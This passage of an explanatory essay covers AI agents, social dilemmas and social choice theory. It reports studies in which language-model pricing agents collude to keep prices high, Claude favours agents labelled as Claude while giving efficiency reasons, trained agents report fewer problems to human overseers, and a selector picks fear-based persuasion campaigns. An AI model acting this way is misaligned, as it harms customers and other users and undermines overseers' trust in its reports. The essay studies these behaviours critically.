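The simplest remedy is to ask the user. She might allow her agent to give away up to $20 a month, or to give up her place in a queue if she isn't in a hurry. Consent can also be conditional, as in the assurance contract for the well. A user could choose an agent that gives its tokens only if the other three users have chosen the same kind of agent, so she would do no worse than with an ordinary loyal agent.

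Such an agent secures the common good while staying loyal to its user. But the agents must be able to verify one another's programs, and a single refusal still stops everyone. Consent buried in a long contract would also mean little, and few people would agree in advance to lose something important for strangers.

Compensation can persuade some of the people who would otherwise refuse. If tonight's charging slot is worth 5 to a car owner and 20 to her neighbour, the neighbour's agent can offer 10 for it and both people gain. The payment has to reach the owner, because she gives up the slot. The agents also have to find out what the slot is worth to each person, although both have reason to exaggerate. Payment cannot make up for some losses, such as a passenger's death.

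A rule that binds all agents, like a toll that every driver pays, removes the advantage of choosing a selfish agent. A single developer cannot impose such a rule, because its rules apply only to its own models. The rule should also cover people who act without an agent, since otherwise a user could play the game herself and free ride on other users' agents. Similarly, the people who said they would avoid a regulated car could go on driving themselves.

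Common rules are also the only one of these remedies that can impose an uncompensated loss on someone who refuses it, so it matters who writes them. A legislature at least has to answer to the people who bear the loss, unlike an agent that makes the same decision privately for each user.

Liability leaves the choice with users and developers but makes them pay for the damage. If an agent can save its user 10 by imposing a cost of 30 on someone else, but the user would have to pay that 30, a loyal agent won't do it, even if it cares only about its user. Liability works best when the damage is large and somebody can trace it to the agent. Nobody will sue over a delay of four seconds, and courts rarely hold people liable for failing to contribute to a common pool.

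Someone must also decide who is liable when a car causes harm. Bonnefon and colleagues asked whether a buyer who knowingly chose one of several moral settings for a car would be to blame for what it did. If she were, she would have a reason to choose a setting less dangerous to pedestrians. If only the manufacturer were liable, it would have a reason not to offer the more dangerous setting. A manufacturer accountable only to its customers would have a reason to protect them even if that put everyone else at greater risk.

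## Who decides what the common good is?

Anyone who writes a rule for every agent has to decide which losses are worth imposing. The obvious method is to add up everyone's payoffs, but other methods are about as easy to defend and would impose the losses on different agents.

### Water for three farms

Suppose three farms lie along a canal. The farmers can leave the gates open, take turns, or send each farm the same amount of water, although much of it leaks away before it reaches the lowest farm. The table shows what each arrangement is worth to each farmer and how it scores under three methods.

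| | Upper farmer | Middle farmer | Lower farmer | Sum | Product | Worst-off farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open gates | 14 | 9 | 1 | 24 | 126 | 1 |
| Taking turns | 9 | 8 | 4 | 21 | 288 | 4 |
| Equal flow | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

Open gates give the largest sum, taking turns gives the largest product, and equal flow is best for the worst-off farmer. If the farmers choose the largest sum, the lower farmer gets 1 when she could have had 5, and if they choose what is best for the worst-off farmer, the upper farmer gets 5 when he could have had 14. Choosing the largest product is a compromise, because the product falls steeply when either farmer's result is close to zero. Compared with open gates, taking turns cuts the upper farmer's result by about a third but quadruples the lower farmer's.

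These scores assume that a 5 means the same to every farmer. Suppose water matters far more to the lower farmer than anyone realised, and her scores should be 10, 40 and 50. The totals become 33, 57 and 60, so equal flow has the highest total. The worst-off farmer now does best with open gates, where nobody scores less than 9. The lower farmer would make the same choices for herself with either set of scores, so nobody can tell from her choices which set is right. Someone has to judge how her gains and losses compare with other people's.

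Comparing products doesn't require that judgement, because all three products grow tenfold and taking turns still wins. But the result depends on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to each of the lower farmer's original numbers would make open gates win.

### The case for adding up

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for the sum in 1955. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as the usual technical argument for having AI systems serve people's combined preferences. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each person maximises expected utility, which means choosing the gamble whose possible results have the highest average value, weighted by their probabilities. It assumes that a planner acting for the group does the same, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Finally, if everybody prefers one gamble to another,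 so must the planner. The planner then has to rank options by

w₁ × (first person's utility) + w₂ × (second person's utility) + …

where the weights stay the same whatever the options are.

An example with two farmers shows why a planner shouldn't measure the common good by multiplying what each person gets. The farmers can have 4 each, or toss a coin for 10, with nothing for the loser. Each expects 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. A planner who maximises the expected product refuses the toss, because the product is 16 without it and zero whoever wins. The planner could instead multiply the two expected values, which gives 25 for the toss. But the planner would then value the toss above either of its possible results, which nobody who maximises expected utility can do.

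The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a planner should sometimes prefer a lottery to choosing the outcome directly. If two people have equal claims to something they can't divide, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to one of them. Harsanyi's planner sees no difference if total welfare is the same. By that reasoning, a military draft by lot is no better than one in which officials pick whom they like, provided the total loss is the same.

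The theorem also doesn't fix the weights. Multiplying the lower farmer's numbers by ten has the same effect as giving her ten times the weight. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, by imagining someone with an equal chance of being each member of the group. On the original numbers, that person would expect 8 from open gates, 7 from taking turns and 5 from equal flow, and so would choose open gates.

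### Separate lives

The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be. But he argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that they shouldn't treat the choice as a bet with known odds, and would instead protect themselves against the worst position.

His deeper objection was that adding up ignores the separateness of persons. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to spare herself more pain later. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, apply the same reasoning to a whole society. But nobody on the canal enjoys the total of 24 that open gates produce. The upper farmer enjoys his 14, which does nothing to compensate the farmer who has 1 for her sacrifice, and the total does not show that sacrifice.

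Utilitarians reply that they respect the separateness of people by counting each person's interests equally. The upper farmer is a separate person too, and equal flow leaves him with 9 less than open gates would. They add that always putting the worst-off first leads to absurd results. If a new canal would give two farmers 1,000 each and leave the third with 4.9 instead of 5, a planner who looked only at the worst-off farmer would reject it. Rawls could answer that he meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, and for goods such as income and opportunity, rather than for every decision about water.

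The objection seems strongest when a large loss falls on the same person repeatedly. Small losses that fall on different people each time come closer to the dentist's bargain, since most people get something back. Prioritarianism, a middle position, gives extra weight to gains for people who have little. For example, a planner who added up the square roots of the farmers' numbers would have them take turns.

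### When only rankings count

A planner who can't compare people's gains might ask them only to rank the options. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this leads to a different difficulty. Suppose a finite group has at least three options, and its members may rank them in any order. No rule can turn their rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
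- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails because it can leave every option losing to another. Suppose the upper farmer ranks open gates first, then turns, then equal flow. The middle farmer ranks turns first, then equal flow, then open gates, and the lower farmer ranks equal flow first, then open gates, then turns. Open gates then beat turns, turns beat equal flow, and equal flow beats open gates, each by two votes to one.

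The Borda count avoids circles but breaks the second condition. With three options, it gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. Suppose three of five farmers rank open gates first, turns second and equal flow last, while the other two rank turns first, equal flow second and open gates last. Turns win with 7 points, against 6 for open gates and 2 for equal flow. If somebody removes equal flow from the ballot, open gates win by three votes to two. Whoever draws up the ballot can therefore choose the winner even if every farmer's preferences stay the same.

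The same problem arises with language models. Developers often train them on many people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this amounts to a Borda count. According to Stanford's chapter, showing people too many answers of one type, such as long ones, changes the rule the training applies.

Arrow's theorem is separate from the problem of untruthful reports, because it holds even if everyone is honest. It applies only when the group uses rankings alone. *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971) points out that a group can escape the theorem by measuring and comparing how strongly people feel. Doing so brings back the question of whether the lower farmer's 5 should be a 50.

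### Other people's business

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that following unanimous preferences can conflict with even a very small amount of personal freedom. Sen thought you should be free to decide some personal matters, such as whether to sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of your neighbours care which you choose. He proved that no rule for collective choice can accept every possible set of preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and let at least two people each decide one such matter for themselves.

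His example concerns two men and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than see it go unread. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude should decide, and he would leave it unread. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide, and he would read it. So Lewd ends up with the book. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so each of the three outcomes loses to another.

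The two men could sign a contract in which Prude reads the book and Lewd leaves it alone. But Prude would want to stop reading as soon as he had signed, so somebody would have to watch him. Another reply, in the tradition of John Stuart Mill, is to use shared preferences to choose a code of rights and then let people do as they like within it. This sometimes means accepting a result even though everybody would prefer a different one.

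Sen's example matters for any agent that tries to satisfy as many preferences as it can. If 100 neighbours each gain 1 from making a man sleep on his back and he loses 60, their total gain is greater than his loss. An agent could ignore preferences about other people's lives, but Stanford's examples of such preferences include wanting others to be treated fairly and not wanting strangers to see bomb-making instructions, so someone has to decide which of them count.

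### A rule learned from votes

Groups can also put the choice of rule to a vote. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at the AI company DeepMind in which a program searched for the rule that would win such a vote. People played ten rounds of the four-player public goods game, with a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins.

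The researchers began with three ways to divide the pool. Equal shares reward free riders. Paying each player 1.6 times her own contribution removes the temptation to free ride but preserves the inequality. The third rule pays players by the fraction of their coins they contribute, so giving 2 out of 2 earns as much as giving 10 out of 10. This favours the poor but gives the rich player little reason to contribute, because if she gives 10 coins and the three others give all 2 of theirs, she gets back only 6.4.

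Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. A second program tested rules on these imitation players and learned which won the most votes. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to use in a final paid game. A rule with three of the four votes had a 75 per cent chance of selection, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

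| Rival to the learned rule | Voters | Share who preferred the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 776 | 66% |
| Pay by coins contributed | 740 | 61% |
| Pay by fraction contributed | 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on simulated selfish players | 736 | 57% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 244 | 62% |

The learned rule mostly paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to those who put in less than about half. Its lead over the rule that paid by fraction came from the more equal groups. In the most unequal groups it got 47 per cent of the votes, which was not statistically different from a tie.

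The rule trained on simulated selfish players failed when players had unequal numbers of coins. It paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who formed a majority, so the rich player soon stopped contributing and the poorer players lost out too. Her power to keep her coins protected her. A minority with nothing to withhold would have no such protection, like the simulated worker whose two colleagues kept electing each other to set his taxes.

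Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority and suggest building in protection for minorities. They also say that their results don't support government by AI. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) add in a later review, *Deep mechanism design*, that researchers still choose whom to sample and how to count the votes, and that participants may try to influence a rule if they know their behaviour will train it. They call training on votes a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership. Saetra et al. (2022) similarly argue in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* that politics is more than economic optimisation, and want developers to explore how AI could help people understand and deliberate.

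The experiment supports the modest conclusion that people can use votes to choose between ways of dividing coins after trying them. Players tended to vote according to how much they had received relative to their coins, so the winning rule was the one that paid more voters well, which isn't always the fairest.

### Treating a chatbot as a voting rule

Most people affected by an AI system never vote on how it behaves. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose a way to measure how much influence they have. They describe a deployed system as a function

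Y = f(X, P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ)

where X is the input, such as a user's question, Y is the answer, and each P is what one stakeholder says it wants. For a given question, the system does the same job as a voting rule, or social choice function, which takes in people's preferences and selects an outcome.

One example is a chatbot that helps pupils choose a university course. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents want information about scholarships, and each university wants to be featured prominently. When a pupil who likes video games asks what to study, the chatbot might list three computer science degrees, and the stakeholders can compare that answer with what they asked for.

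Bachmann and colleagues take their tests from voting theory. First, stating a preference shouldn't leave a stakeholder with a worse answer than staying silent would. Second, the system shouldn't give one answer when everyone prefers another that it could have given. Since AI systems are unpredictable, testers would count how often these failures occur. A simple check is to compare the system's answer with the one it gives when it ignores all the stakeholders. If everyone prefers the answer that ignores them, the system has failed the second test.

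These tests can identify a bad system, but they don't settle who should make a sacrifice. On the canal, all three arrangements are Pareto efficient, because any switch that helps one farmer hurts another. Open gates pass a majority test, because two of the three farmers prefer them. Equal treatment isn't enough either, since a system that ignores everybody treats them all equally. It is more useful to check whether the same group keeps losing over time, such as a small university that the chatbot never lists despite its suitable courses. To avoid this, the farmers could use open gates in some years and equal flow in others.

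The framework has not yet been tested in experiments. It excludes the company that controls the system from the list of stakeholders, because the company chooses the function. Bachmann and colleagues therefore also want collective decisions during development, including on whether to build a system at all and which data to use.

### Choosing the voters, the questions and the count

Anyone who designs such a procedure has to make three choices. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls them standing (who counts), measurement (how to find out what they value) and aggregation (how to combine the answers). Designers can't make these choices by consulting society's combined values, because the choices determine what those values are.

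Any of the three could determine how the farmers share their water. If the lower farmer has no standing, the sum, the product and the worst-off rule all select open gates. If she can register three agents that each report her original numbers, taking turns gives the largest sum, and with eight agents equal flow does. Baum warns that the same trick would be possible if AI systems ever got standing of their own. A designer could also measure her values on a different scale, or pick whichever scoring rule gives the answer he wants, and then defend his choice with a respectable argument that wasn't his real reason for it.

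The common good depends on whose interests are counted, even when nobody adds voters. The two simulated firms that divided their market gained less than their customers lost, so their collusion served the common good only if the customers' interests are excluded.

In Baum's more extreme examples, a system follows the values of everyone now alive, so a group that had killed its opponents would have more influence over it. Past genocides would also affect the system. The values of Indigenous peoples, for instance, would have had more weight if more of them had survived. But Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include teaching ethics and campaigning for women's right to vote, so he doesn't want to prevent all of it. He concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good manipulation from bad. For example, they might let people's combined values guide a system only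 where this wouldn't greatly reduce welfare. Somebody must still choose that standard, and Baum accepts that designers can manipulate any ethical framework.

### Are preferences the right thing to count?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are only evidence of what matters to people. Most users might say that they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but a developer can't learn from this whether the writers should have a veto. People also adapt to bad conditions. A farmer who has been short of water all her life may have learned to want little, and a planner who relied on what she said she wanted would keep giving her little. Some values also may not be comparable on a common scale.

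Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have each AI system follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming others. People who can't agree on how to rank every outcome may still agree on rules like these. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that any developer has an incentive to build an AI that serves everyone impartially, and think that building one would concentrate too much power.

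The outcome of a negotiation depends on what happens if it fails. If the farmers would otherwise have equal flow, the lower farmer will refuse both alternatives unless her neighbours compensate her. If they would otherwise get no water at all, she might accept any of the three. And if the upper farmer can open his gate, he has no reason to settle for less than 14. A fair agreement therefore needs either a fair starting point or a requirement that nobody could reasonably reject the terms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards the second condition but leave its details open.

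When people can't agree, one proposal is to follow the norms they would have agreed to, and another is to let each party run its own system if it hardly affects anyone else. Separate systems are little help in a social dilemma, because each party's choices affect the others. Relying on a hypothetical agreement gives whoever works out its terms much of the power that Baum warns about.

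## What is lost when agents put the group first?

A group can agree on its common good and still harm outsiders by pursuing it. Sellers who cooperate on prices take money from their customers, and agents that look after their own kind may neglect everybody else. Members can also lose if they stop saying what they think or if someone frightens them into contributing.

### Cooperation against the customers

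In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and adds 2 to the other player's score. Suppose the players are two shops and cooperating means charging a high price, with customers losing 1.5 points for each shop that does this. If a shop gives its rival's profit a weight of *w*, raising its price changes its objective by −1 + 2w, so it raises the price if *w* is more than one half. The same concern for others that solved the public goods game then produces a cartel. If the shop gives its customers the same weight as its rival, the change is −1 + 2w − 1.5w, or −1 + 0.5w, so it keeps its price low unless it cares more than twice as much about others as about itself.

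Shops can also keep prices high without caring about each other, because a shop that undercuts its rival today may face a price war tomorrow. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn this by trial and error. Each program estimated what every price would earn in the long run, given the prices that the sellers had recently charged. After each round, it revised its estimate for the price it had just used:

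new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next round)

where α sets how fast the program learns and δ how much it values the future. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried one at random.

The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below a monopolist's but well above the competitive level. Nobody had told them to collude, and they could not communicate. If one undercut the other, a period of low prices followed, and then both gradually returned to the old level. This punishment is evidence of collusion, because high prices alone could be a mistake. In an earlier study, the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak had found high prices even among programs with no memory, which could not have punished a rival for undercutting.

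These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and later researchers found that the result depended on details such as how the programs experimented. Language models can adapt much faster. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents running the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices. The agents saw their own sales and profits but had to work out how customers responded to prices. The researchers made some agents patient and others short-sighted by telling them how far ahead to maximise profit.

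| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a program like Calvano's that kept learning | 8% |
| A patient agent on a large model and one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
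| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and his colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile, since real sellers differ in patience, data and software. A short-sighted seller has more to gain from undercutting, and one that can't see its rival's prices doesn't know when to retaliate. But a difference in model size hardly helped customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Competing firms may also buy the same model, and many local markets have only two or three sellers.

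*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that the outcome depends on what the agents can see. In one market, the cheaper seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that saw their rival's past prices and set a new price every round kept prices high, but those that saw only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level. In a second market, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices more than any other single change, though results varied widely between runs.

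One run shows how little agreement sellers need to raise prices together. A language model competed against a simple rule that raised its price by one step after every round with a sale and lowered it after every round without one. From the third round, the model matched the rule's price. Sellers with equal prices split the customers, so the rule kept making sales and raising its price. By the 21st round, both sellers charged the maximum.

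Regulators could make collusion harder by limiting what sellers know about one another's prices. Similar limits would do harm in a fishery, because crews need to know one another's catches to tell whether anyone is cheating. Instructions are less certain to work. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to a prompt about avoiding collusion, but in the market run by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a written ban did little and published penalties worked much better.

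### Favouring the family

The outsider who loses may be another agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were generous to one another, but nearly all of them were copies of the same model. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether models treat other models differently depending on who made them. All three researchers are at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and Anthropic makes Claude, one of the models they tested.

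The study defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for its own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm another. It measured apparent regard, meaning behaviour that fits this description whatever its cause. An agent may share because it wants to use resources efficiently, is copying human manners, or thinks of the other agent as part of itself. The study also leaves open whether models have any welfare to consider.

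The researchers put five models into seven settings. In one, a manager could comfort a subordinate agent that had received abusive comments. In another, a model could help a peer that was stuck on a mathematical proof. Two others measured what a model would give up:

- In a shared computing queue, the model had six jobs of about 18 minutes each, which took up all the time available. A newcomer had six jobs of about three minutes and could finish none of them unless the model gave up a place.
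- In a software-testing service, the model had just enough capacity for its own six batches of tests. By giving up the capacity for one and a half batches, it could let another agent finish all 12 of its much smaller ones.

The table shows how each model treated another copy of itself and how it treated the other four models.

| | Own jobs given up in the queue, for a copy | Own jobs given up in the queue, for others | Sessions in which it shared test capacity, with a copy | Sessions in which it shared test capacity, with others |
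|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.5% | 17.7% | 75% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.3% | 21.7% | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 17.3% | 90% | 85% |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.7% | 41.4% | 50% | 98% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.9% | 18.5% | 100% | 98% |

The queue gives no reliable evidence that any model favoured copies of itself. Grok gave very little to other Groks, but as the newcomer it seldom asked any model for a place. Claude clearly favoured other Claudes in the testing service. In 40 further sessions between two Claudes, the first shared 67.5 per cent of the time. Across all seven settings, Claude showed apparent regard towards Claude models 48 per cent of the time and towards others 36 per cent. Gemini also favoured its own family on average, mainly when managing or working alongside another agent.

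Claude seems to have responded to the other agent's name alone. In a third setting, about procurement, the researchers switched the labels. Claude gave resources 51 per cent of the time to a GPT-5.5 agent labelled as Claude, and 15 per cent of the time to a Claude agent labelled as GPT-5.5. An agent may have good reason to trust a real copy of itself, since it can predict what the copy will do, but a dishonest agent could exploit trust in a name by claiming to be a Claude. Claude's explanations usually didn't mention identity. It tended to describe sharing with supposed Claudes as efficient, and to say it refused others because it needed to focus on its own task.

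This kind of bias would matter to people whose agents deal with one another. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender's agent that offers less credit to customers who send a GPT agent than to those who send a Claude agent. A model that favours its own family may also be a poor choice to check that family's work.

A clear role can remove much of the difference in how Claude responds to different models. When the researchers told Claude that allocating capacity between the two services was part of its job, it shared almost every time, whichever of two models was asking. It almost never shared when told that it was responsible only for its own service.

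### When nobody disagrees

When copies of an agent always agree, their extra votes add no information, and the same is true of people who defer to one another. Nine independent judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time reach the right majority verdict about 90 per cent of the time. If eight of them defer to the ninth, the verdict is right only 70 per cent of the time, although it is unanimous and so looks more convincing than a vote of five to four.

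Judges can lose part of this advantage even if each reasons carefully. Suppose they give their opinions in turn, each wants to be right, and each follows her own view when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two agree, the third should join them even if she privately disagrees, since two opinions outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, because her stated opinion tells them nothing new. The first two agree 58 per cent of the time, and the other seven judgements then go unused. Overall, the group is right about 84 per cent of the time.

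The third judge would help the group by saying what she thinks, even though she is wrong 70 per cent of the time when the first two disagree with her. Dissent can therefore serve the common good while making the dissenter's own record worse, and an agent that put the group first would still voice its disagreement. The danger comes from agents that have learned to be agreeable instead. The agents in Avalon-M1 became more helpful to one another during training, while their reports of problems to human overseers mostly became less frequent.

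People also hide what they want. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used it to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many people had supported their governments in public while disliking them in private, so each could believe that few others felt the same way.

Kuran's explanation relies on people differing in how many others must speak out before they will. Suppose ten fishing crews all privately dislike a catch limit. The first will complain whatever the others do. The second and third will each complain once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. Only the first crew complains, so the limit looks popular. If the second crew becomes slightly bolder and needs only one other complaint, it speaks, then the third does, and soon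 all ten have complained, though none has changed its opinion of the limit.

A group whose members hide their objections can't tell a rule that people support from one they only obey. It also can't learn who is worse off under the rule, so it doesn't know whom to compensate or exempt. Kuran argued that concealment eventually also affects what people know, because those who never hear an objection may never think of it themselves.

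An AI agent's user may have hidden wishes even if the agent has none. If a thousand agents give way without reporting what their users lose, the group sees agreement and doesn't learn about the losses. Some silence is useful, because a group that argues over every decision gets little done, but the group needs to hear about a large loss before it can decide whether the loss is worthwhile.

### Cooperation by fear

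A planner whose only goal is cooperation may use whatever method produces the most of it. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) studied this in a simulated network of 80 agents, a few of which had many connections. Every ten steps, the language model Llama 3.3 70B proposed a campaign to make the agents more cooperative. The researchers added other versions, many of them deliberately manipulative, bringing the total to six candidates.

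They compared three ways of choosing a campaign. With no limits, the selector chose the campaign predicted to raise cooperation most, which all ten times was one that used fear and targeted the best-connected agents. With fixed limits, it rejected campaigns that used fear, exaggerated, misled or pushed too hard, and chose the most forceful of the rest. Full governance added a penalty for pressure, weakened each campaign by 30 per cent and made its effects fade faster.

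The researchers scored each method by multiplying four numbers between 0 and 1:

score = cooperation × autonomy × honesty × fairness

Agents have less autonomy as they come under more pressure. Honesty, which the paper calls epistemic integrity, falls when campaigns distort what agents believe, and fairness falls when some agents are pressured much more than others.

| | Cooperation | Autonomy | Honesty | Fairness | Score |
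|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.959 | 0.888 | 0.645 |
| Fixed limits | 0.802 | 0.960 | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.733 |
| Full governance | 0.770 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.741 |

The 80 agents were equations, so these figures don't show how people or language models respond to fear. In one equation, pressure increased an agent's chance of cooperating. Another set autonomy equal to 1 minus 0.18 times the average pressure, adjusted for how easily each agent was influenced. The researchers therefore assumed the conflict between cooperation and autonomy rather than discovering it.

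The ranking also depends on how much weight each quality gets. On cooperation and autonomy alone, full governance scores 0.758 and having no limits scores 0.757. If cooperation is given more weight by cubing it before multiplying, having no limits beats full governance by 0.49 to 0.44. Fixed limits overtake full governance when cooperation is raised only to the power of 1.3.

Under de Curtò and de Zarzà's formula, an 11 per cent rise in cooperation cancels a 10 per cent fall in autonomy, even though they defend multiplying the four qualities on the ground that none can substitute for another. If nobody ran a campaign and the agents' dispositions stayed at their starting average, about 65 per cent would still cooperate. With perfect marks for the other three qualities, that outcome would score 0.65, almost the same as the campaigns of fear. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be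 frightened into cooperating would be unlikely to consider the two outcomes equal.

Asking the agents afterwards whether they were content wouldn't settle whether they had lost anything. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that satisfying a preference someone else induced in a person does not benefit her in the same way as satisfying one she formed herself. Otherwise, a planner could justify almost any demand by first making people want to meet it.

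This objection cannot apply to all persuasion, since people form most of their preferences with some influence from others. Truthfully telling a conditional cooperator that most of her neighbours have contributed lets her act on a preference she already had. Lying to her about the neighbours, or frightening her so that she doesn't stop to think, is much harder to defend.

### What safeguards cost

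To protect the members who lose out, groups can limit what anyone may demand of them, let them leave, hear their appeals, compensate them and protect their right to object. Each safeguard can reduce cooperation.

In the equations simulated by de Curtò and de Zarzà, fixed limits lowered the cooperation rate by about 7 percentage points, and further controls lowered it by another 3. Perrier treats some rights as tradable and others as protected, and keeps the protected ones out of welfare comparisons. That avoids deciding how much cooperation a person's autonomy is worth, but it can prevent a sacrifice that would save lives. In the case of the underwater crew, all eight die if nobody volunteers to leave and nobody may be forced to.

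Being free to leave a group protects people from demands that would make them worse off than they would be outside it. In the public goods game where the fourth player gets no share of the pool, she would leave and keep her 20 tokens. The other three would turn their 60 tokens into 96, so the four players' total would fall from 128 to 116. Exit works only where the group can exclude leavers from its benefits, because otherwise everyone would have a reason to leave. Another drawback, which the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), is that the people who leave first may be those who would have complained most effectively.

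Some models include a way for the subject of an experiment to quit, even when they aren't asked to. When Cassel and colleagues told models to design experiments that set another model an impossible task, Claude included one in 29 per cent of cases, GPT in 18 per cent and Gemini in 2 per cent. But in a sample of 160 experiments that Claude built to study distress, 56 per cent included a hint to the subject that it might be unable to finish the task, which could distort the results.

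Compensation need not reduce the total, and it could persuade the player who gets no share of the pool to stay. The right to leave gives her bargaining power, because to keep her the others must pay her more than the 20 tokens she would keep by leaving. But members may exaggerate their losses, and some losses cannot be repaid.

Appeals help when a general rule falls unusually hard on one person. In the village of 100 that draws lots for a job, suppose the job is a burden of 50 for most people but 250 for one in ten. Without appeals, the average burden is 70. If everyone picked gets a hearing that correctly excuses those facing 250, the burden falls to 50, and the village holds about 1.1 hearings on average before somebody serves. Appeals are then worthwhile if each hearing adds a burden of less than 18. If people can lie at hearings without being caught, everybody claims to be a special case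 and nobody does the job.

Protected dissent does little harm when it takes the form of a secret vote before any discussion. With such a vote, the nine judges would again be right 90 per cent of the time instead of 84. Dissent is riskier when the group is deciding whether to keep up a sacrifice, because conditional cooperators who hear many objections may expect others to stop contributing and stop first. A group can reduce this risk by letting members object while still requiring them to comply, so that a crew may argue against the catch limit at every meeting but must keep to it. Even so, one crew's complaint could prompt the other nine to complain too, and the group might drop the limit whether or not the fish needed it.
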